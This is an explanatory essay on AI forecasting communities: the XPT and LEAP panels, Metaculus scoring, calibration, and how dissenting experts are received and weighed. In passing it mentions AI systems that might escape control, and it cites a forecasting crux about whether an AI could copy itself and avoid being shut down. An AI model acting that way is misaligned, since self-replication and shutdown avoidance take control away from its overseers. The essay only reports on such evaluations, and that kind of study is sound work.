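# How AI forecasting communities treat dissenting experts, and how to weigh experts whose predictions failed

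## Who forecasts AI progress and what makes a forecast wrong

AI forecasters try to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what effects they will have. Some questions are narrow, such as the best score any system will reach on a particular test by the end of the year. Others are broad, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe this century, or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly a system that does nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Forecasters can differ by decades on the dates and by a factor of more than a hundred on the risks. Most of the broad questions have no answer yet, so much of the argument is about whose judgement to trust, and several of the people involved have made predictions that failed.

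### The forecasting communities

A forecasting community is a group that makes, scores or debates forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruits panels and asks them carefully worded questions. In 2022 it convened 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on nuclear, biological and AI risks. FRI later checked their short-range answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP draws on more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 forecasters chosen for their past accuracy.

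Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can put a probability on a question and receive a score once the outcome is known. It covers many topics, but its stated focus is AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Its headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very fast progress. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, training runs and test scores, which other forecasters extrapolate. AI Digest publishes explainers and runs surveys in which the public forecasts the coming year's results.

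LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are discussion sites. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, and long arguments about AI risk have been common there from the start. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Members of both sites also take part in the other communities. According to a reader's comment under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which quotes the tournament report, about 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

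### Four kinds of expert

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, but it is not obvious that this helps them foresee progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of such researchers, raises this doubt. In politics, a long-term study had found that experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The survey's grounds for optimism were that progress in fields like computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even where single breakthroughs were unpredictable, and that AI researchers could exploit similar regularities in their own field. Later surveys have not settled the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that the median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The shift could reflect learning from events,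 or the old habit of placing AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the current year.

AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might escape control or do harm, and how to prevent it. They know the arguments about risk better than most machine-learning researchers do. But people tend to enter the field because they already find those arguments convincing, so agreement within the field that the risk is serious is partly a result of who joined.

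Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy on many scored questions. Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name to the most accurate two percent of participants in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. A company, Good Judgment Inc, now certifies others from its own open tournaments. The questions in those contests were mostly geopolitical, and the XPT's organisers said the superforecasters' record was over short horizons. A commenter on the announcement found in the report that this meant zero to two years.

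Public commentators include academics, journalists and the heads of AI companies. They make predictions in essays, interviews and posts, usually without a score. Some are also domain experts, meaning they have professional knowledge of the subject. Their predictions can differ greatly from those of panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

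Studies of expert forecasts include only the experts who agree to take part. One commenter on the XPT noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Nobody has tested that guess on the participants, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about what experts think.

### Dissent depends on the room

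A dissenter here is an expert whose forecast differs sharply from the prevailing one in a particular community, so a forecast that is orthodox in one community can make someone a dissenter in another. In spring 2023, FRI brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that by the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. A safety researcher at 20% is therefore a dissenter among superforecasters, while on LessWrong the dissenter is a superforecaster at 0.12%.

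A forecaster can be more pessimistic than one group and more optimistic than another, and so count as a dissenter in both. In the XPT, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes together, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers on both forums, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that all these numbers were pretty low. He had earlier given 33% for extinction from AI alone, and he knew plenty of people whose estimates were higher.

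Experts gave higher odds of extinction than superforecasters did, but in the LEAP survey of April and May 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

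A single forecaster can also expect less progress than the experts on one question and more on another. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained two of his forecasts in an interview with FRI. He expected driverless vehicles to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3%. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2030, about twice the median of either group.

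### Inside views, outside views and other people's views

Mayland's two answers also illustrate two ways of forecasting. An outside view starts from how often similar cases turned out a certain way, while an inside view starts from a detailed model of the case at hand. For driverless taxis, he relied mostly on the outside view. He looked at how other technologies had spread, took the share of 0.27% at the end of 2024, and judged that it was doubling every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and six give 17.3% for 2030.

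The same method would have given only about a 4% chance that anyone solves one of the six remaining mathematics problems in a given five years. He estimates that the original seven are roughly a century old on average, and mathematicians have solved one, which makes one solution in about 700 problem-years. He instead based his 40% on the pace of AI progress and above all on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution.

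Choosing an outside view takes judgement. The sceptics in the 2023 project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. Both groups appealed to past cases but disagreed about which ones AI resembles, and they could not settle that by counting frequencies.

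Hassabis's influence on Mayland's number raises the distinction between a personal credence, which is the probability someone reaches from their own reasoning, and an all-things-considered credence, which is the one they hold after adjusting for what others think. Deference is moving towards another person's belief because that person holds it. Suppose a mathematician works out 40% for herself, then learns that a panel she respects stands at 20%. If she gives the panel the same weight as herself, her all-things-considered credence is 30%. Both numbers are honest, but readers can easily misread her if they don't know which one she has published. Ten people who each worked out 30% alone supply much more evidence than ten who moved to 30% after reading one another's forecasts.

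### When is a forecast wrong?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass some test within a year, and it passes. This result alone can't show whether she made a mistake or had bad luck, because she allowed for it to happen one time in ten. It does favour a rival who gave 60%, since that forecast made the result six times as likely as hers did. Testing whether her 10% forecasts are accurate requires collecting many of them and counting how many came true. Five out of fifty would match her forecasts, while twenty-five would suggest she should have given those events about a 50% chance.

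Taken literally, a statement that AI will not pass the test this year gives a pass zero probability, so a single pass refutes it. The speaker probably meant "very unlikely", but nobody can tell afterwards whether that meant 10% or 0.1%, and the speaker can claim whichever looks better. Words like "might" make a forecast impossible to refute. For example, Hassabis's remark that a solution might be a year and a half away is compatible with any outcome.

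A numerical forecast can still be ambiguous, because it is only as clear as its question. LEAP's mathematics question depends on recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027. On his reading of the rules, that forecast would still be correct if a flawless AI proof were published in 2026, but anyone who had read it as a forecast about what AI can do would consider it badly wrong.

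Another LEAP question asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. FRI at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability of the event, and FRI changed the report's wording. The objection was sound, because a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid.

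### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Some researchers, including Merkle and Hartman (2018) in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every yes/no score, to 0.18 and 0.98 in this example. Comparing scores from sources that use different conventions can therefore make a good forecaster look bad.

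Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens her expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had known nothing and said 50%. A scoring rule is called "proper" if honesty gives the best average score.

Metaculus uses another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A forecaster who is wrong at 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who is wrong at 99.9% gets 0.998, which is barely worse. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 between the same two forecasts. A wrong forecast of 100% would score minus infinity, so the platform only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Metaculus prefers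 the log score because the rare, consequential events it cares about involve such extreme probabilities.

Under either rule, a score on a single question reveals little about a forecaster's skill. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an event with an 80% chance of happening, where one forecaster says 80% and another says 99%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the higher score, 99 points to 68 on the platform's scale. The overconfidence shows only over many such questions, where the forecaster who says 99% averages −34 points and the one who says 80% averages +28. A person who becomes famous for one bold and correct call about AI may be similarly overconfident.

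### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Merkle and Hartman present a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy that separates the two. The mean Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty reflects how hard the questions were and is the same for everyone who answers them.

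Suppose there are twenty questions, ten that sound hard and ten that sound easier. One of the hard-sounding questions and five of the easier-sounding ones resolve "yes", for a total of six.

| Forecaster | Hard-sounding questions | Easier-sounding questions | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
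| Clara | 40% | 80% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely than others. Ben is equally well calibrated and can also rank events by how likely they are. Clara ranks them exactly as well as Ben, but her forecasts are all 30 points too high, so her score is worse than Anna's. She may still be a more useful adviser than Anna, because a listener who knows her bias can subtract 30 points from each forecast and get Ben's. Likewise, an expert whose AI predictions are always too early or always too late can be useful if they get the order of events right.

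The separation is harder with AI questions. Merkle and Hartman point out that the formula suits repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. When the questions mix test scores, company valuations and new laws, the share that resolve "yes" has no clear meaning, and it changes with how the organisers phrase the questions.

### The novice and the two experts

Most people who follow these disputes cannot check the forecasters' reasoning themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the general problem of a novice who faces two experts who contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to judge between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she could still use: the arguments the two experts offer, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track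 records.

Arguments give a novice limited help in choosing between experts, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and she cannot tell whether they are true. The statements she can check are exoteric. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and take that as a sign of greater knowledge, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. In AI forecasting, even well-prepared listeners get little from each other's arguments. The two groups in FRI's 2023 project could summarise each other's arguments well, but after eight weeks the sceptics' median had only moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the discussion.

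Goldman argues that counting the experts who agree works only if they are at least partly independent. The same goes for counting credentials, which he treats as agreement from the people who award them. He uses Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her belief then doubles the odds in the claim's favour, which takes a novice from 50% to 67%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the belief separately doubles the odds again, to 80%. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement leaves the novice at 67%. This holds even if he follows her only 40% of the time in both cases. A thousand forum members who took their AGI date from the same few essays may therefore add little to the essays, and superforecasters who share training and habits of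 thought pose a similar problem.

Outsiders can see interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Heads of AI companies have an obvious stake in how capable people think their products will become. Safety researchers have a less obvious stake. A commenter on the 2023 project observed that they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Goldman adds that novices will have a hard time detecting a bias shared by an entire field.

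Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. An expert who is repeatedly right before the rest of us can check must have some knowledge we lack, particularly when there were too many possible answers for guessing to work. Correct answers to yes/no questions about AI are much weaker evidence, since a guesser can expect to get half of them right.

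The method works only for outcomes that a novice can verify. Herrmann (2022) extends this limit to formal rules for weighting experts by their past success in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*. A forecast of next year's test scores becomes exoteric within months, but a forecast of extinction by 2100 will stay esoteric for the lifetime of most people now reading it, so they can judge the forecaster only by answers to shorter-range questions. FRI asks how far anyone should trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side proves mostly right about the AI of 2030. The XPT's organisers collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 from the same people to find out whether accuracy at short range goes with accuracy at long range, but the comparison with the 2050 forecasts can't be made until the middle of the century.

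## How AI forecasting communities receive experts who disagree

Forecasters respond in several ways to people who dispute predictions that cannot be checked yet, such as those for 2100. Some attribute the disagreement to ignorance, some try to resolve it through debate, some correct their own work, and some thank the critic but change nothing. Researchers have measured whether scepticism is associated with ignorance and how much debate reduces disagreement. The evidence for the other two responses consists of individual cases and participants' recollections.

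### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have never properly encountered their arguments. In a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for signs of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

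Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

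Respondents who knew the safety ideas were less inclined to dismiss the risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The square of that is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

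The correlation only weakly supports that, because the cause could run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, and they pick up the vocabulary as they read. The safety researchers in the sample probably strengthen the correlation too. They learn these terms at work, and on a scale from 1 to 5 they rated their agreement that the risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A few such respondents would produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. The response rate was also low, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

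The survey also included a small experiment that could test cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. This is evidence against the hope that a quick explanation will persuade sceptics. It provides little evidence about the effect of months of study, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage.

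Sceptics can also attribute the disagreement to the other side's ignorance, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. One participant in the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament, wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried camp understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with the substantial critiques. Each side may be right about the gaps in the other's knowledge, and we can't tell from the survey which gap matters more for predicting the future.

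In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The respondents therefore don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics either, since an expert who thinks a danger is exaggerated may still want people to work on it.

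### Paying people to persuade each other

The XPT ran a much longer test of argument, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts taking part from June to October 2022. They forecast alone first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they could read another team's reasoning. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay participants for accuracy, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. Predicting others' forecasts gave participants a reason to learn what the other side believed.

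The two groups still ended far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk in the tournament, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. They were closer on how to respond, and both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

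Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate arose because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. Ideal reasoners who examine evidence together should instead move closer to agreement. In support of their explanation, the researchers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The same people also overestimated how much AI risk other participants would predict.

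This pattern fits the explanation, but it has other possible explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next two years. People may overestimate how worried others are just because they spend time among people who share their worry. The evidence also concerns only one side, and the superforecasters did not change their views much either.

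Participants' accounts suggest that the format hindered discussion, though these are anecdotes from people who chose to comment. One said that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A biology expert could not convince the superforecasters that engineered pathogens were a serious danger, partly because the rules on hazardous information limited what he could tell them. On the AI questions, he went along with everyone else's predictions, so his forecast made the group look more unanimous without adding any evidence.

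Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most of the others, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a participant whose objection, unlike the general suspicion of hype, was specific enough for McCluskey to answer with a book. The participant found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant came to see the problem as solvable.

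Some of the measured gap may also depend on how people express very small chances. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. When a commenter raised this, an FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters should both be less susceptible, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. The commenter accepted that, but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter.

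The results then went to a wider audience, many of whom had much higher estimates. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the plan had been to reach a consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. As a compromise, he suggested that people who still disagreed with the panel could act on the outside view while still stating their own inside-view estimate, so that others would not count the panel's opinion twice. One participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% wrote that the results hardly affected his forecast. McCluskey did not know how far to adjust, because he had seen little evidence that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has argued more generally against deferring to superforecasters on AI. Their defenders can reply that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute,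 superforecasters did as well overall as the experts on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

FRI's 2023 project with worried participants and sceptics avoided several of these obstacles by covering only AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

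The gap between the medians shrank slightly, to about 20 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median moved. If each group had given the other's median the same weight as its own, both would have finished near 12.5%. Both groups had spent hours reading and could summarise each other's arguments, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

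That omission bears on one of the main differences FRI found. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and more steps would lower it further. But if survival depends on five independent safeguards all working, each with an 80% chance, the same calculation puts the chance of survival at 33% and the chance of disaster at 67%. The two sides can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which outcome requires many things to happen.

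Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued about who bears the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried group needed long arguments because it was predicting a departure from all past experience, whereas a sceptic only had to point out that nothing like this had ever happened. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable. If an argument fails to move a group of intelligent people selected for their predictions, he wrote, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. His inference depends on how relevant their past successes are to AI, which the worried group disputes.

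The participants also looked for cruxes, which FRI defines as questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted such a demonstration before they would accept the theory, and the worried participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. But FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points, or about 5%.

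Small numbers are unsurprising here because each person's estimate already takes into account the answers they think likely. If one question could be expected to bring two people together, they would probably disagree less already. The groups were also uncertain about different things. The worried group cared most about research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and evidence that AI systems seek power. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, would have changed few minds in either group.

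Most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction.

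Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. If so, an outsider may have the best chance of changing a community's views by persuading one of its respected members. A whole group can also keep its view because everyone is waiting for someone else to change first.

Scientists in other fields who have run joint projects with their opponents report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% found it complicated. These figures are self-reported and include small refinements of a theory as well as complete changes of mind. Many of the projects also had new experiments to learn from, whereas the AI participants were arguing about events up to 77 years away.

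### Criticism that changed published work

Criticism has had more visible results when it concerned a specific error. For example, the critic who first raised the objection to LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress on the Effective Altruism Forum began with a smaller complaint about how the results were presented. Panelists had to pick whichever of the three scenarios best matched reality, so the critic argued that the report should not have shown the results as plain probabilities of each scenario. FRI agreed to fix this in a later version.

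The critic then noticed the larger problem, that panelists had been forecasting a share of votes. A physicist who blogs as titotal discussed the point with FRI and published a full explanation. FRI had originally reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed both the report and its forum announcement to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario.

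The correction changed what readers could infer from the panelists' numbers, though not the numbers themselves. This matters because people quote such figures as evidence of what experts believe. The correction came from someone outside FRI who was sceptical of near-term AGI, and it succeeded because anyone could compare the wording of the question with that of the result.

In 2025 titotal also published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the calculations behind the AI Futures Project's scenario. One of the project's methods extrapolated AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 months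 and the third 4.86. Infinitely many doublings then take 60 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at an hour or at a second. titotal objected that the forecast depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and that there was little evidence for that shape.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, replied publicly, accepting some of the criticisms but defending the idea of accelerating growth. His side argues that going from month-long to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, and that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have no finite limit on the length of tasks it could complete. This is a reason to think the curve might bend upwards, but it doesn't establish the 10%. The project replaced the model at the end of the year. Because the team had published its assumptions and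 code, a critic with no standing in the group could show how much each assumption mattered.

In 2026, Good Judgment Inc, the superforecasting company, objected to what FRI had emphasized in reporting a set of forecasts. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters, and it had asked the LEAP panel when AI would surpass them. FRI's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group because their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of those who predicted an early date had also argued that AI surpassing superforecasters on the benchmark wouldn't mean much.

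Their reasons were that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, that many of the questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, where computers have an advantage, and that new systems entered every two weeks. Each new entry is another chance for a system to beat the human score by luck. If each system has only a 2% chance of doing so, and fifty try independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. FRI's full report included these doubts, so Good Judgment was complaining about their omission from the summary. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in how people interpret the benchmark, but readers can check its complaint against the report. A summary that gives only a dissenter's number can make her appear to support a conclusion she rejects.

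Some opponents have instead written down what they agree on. In November 2025, several members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI would probably master most existing tests before long and might still fail at mundane tasks. They still disagreed about dates, but the statement made clear that high test scores alone would not settle that disagreement.

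### Polite neglect and open contempt

Some sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum say that other members usually respond to them courteously and then ignore them. One wrote that "people nod politely or tiptoe around things". This critic attributes the response to the community's high opinion of its own reasoning, which leads members to assume that if the case for imminent AGI had obvious holes, somebody would already have found them, so a newcomer who claims to see one is probably mistaken. That inference would be reasonable if many members had checked the arguments independently, but it is weak if most of them are relying on others to have checked.

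The critic also complained that AGI forecasts are hard to hold to account, but conceded another member's point that practically everyone who gives a probability can say afterwards that the less likely outcome happened. The critic replied that election modellers can at least publish their code, list their polls and measure how far each poll missed. Outsiders can inspect much less of an AGI forecast that comes mainly from someone's intuition. This is a fair criticism of many personal estimates, but it applies less to forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, whose published workings made titotal's critique possible.

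It is hard to say how common polite neglect is, because a member who has considered an objection and rejected it may behave just like one who has ignored it, thanking the critic and keeping the same forecast. Outsiders can tell them apart only if the member explains which step of the objection fails. The forum also has counterexamples. The LEAP correction started there, and members have argued at length over the failed predictions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in AI risk.

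AI researchers were openly hostile to an earlier dissenter, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that early successes in AI would not lead to general intelligence, because human understanding does not consist of following explicit rules. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, answered with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later recalled that he was the only member of the AI community seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. Researchers were pleased when Dreyfus, who had been scornful of chess programs, lost a game to one. The loss was a fair answer to his scorn, but it had no bearing on whether rules could capture ordinary understanding. AI researchers later turned away from hand-written rules too, although the neural networks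 that replaced those rules have gone much further than Dreyfus's pessimism suggested.

### What lets a dissenter change a forecast

There appears to be no systematic study of how AI forecasting communities receive dissent. Such a study would have to collect criticisms from the start, including those that nobody answered, and record the forecasts before and after each one. It would also have to compare similar objections from insiders and outsiders, since a community might welcome a correction from a member that it would dismiss from an outsider. People mostly remember the cases that led to a public response, so these communities probably look more receptive than they are.

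When criticism did lead to changes, the critic had usually found something that others could check without accepting the critic's view of AI, such as the wording of a question or the behaviour of an equation. Someone inside the organisation also had the authority to change the text and was willing to do so. An objection to a whole way of thinking about the future is harder to check independently, and nobody has the authority to settle it by changing a text. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project could not correct the worried group's extinction forecast as they could a mislabelled figure, because the two groups disagreed about how much weight such reasoning deserves.

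Metaculus and FRI usually report medians, which keep a few wild answers from distorting the group's forecast but also limit how much one well-informed dissenter can change it. In a panel of 101 people, the median is the 51st answer when ranked from lowest to highest. If one member moves from 1% to 90%, the median moves by at most one place in the ranking, which often barely changes its value, while the average rises by almost a percentage point. To shift the median much, a dissenter has to persuade many of the people near the middle.

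Publishing the spread of forecasts keeps minority views visible. In LEAP's early surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less. Organisers can also recruit more people who hold the minority view. FRI's chief executive has written that few of its experts expect the transformative effects that AI company leaders and safety researchers commonly discuss, which has made it difficult to test the two schools against each other. FRI now aims to collect more forecasts from people who do expect those effects, to compare the two schools' accuracy as questions resolve.

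## The view that weight should follow scored accuracy

One way to decide whom to trust is to have everyone forecast the same questions, then give the people whose forecasts were more accurate more influence over the group's next forecast. A listener who follows this rule doesn't have to understand the experts' arguments or guess their motives, and she treats dissenters like anyone else. Supporters of the rule add that the usual alternatives, such as credentials, experience and reputation, are poor guides to who will be right.

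### Credentials, fame and repeated accuracy

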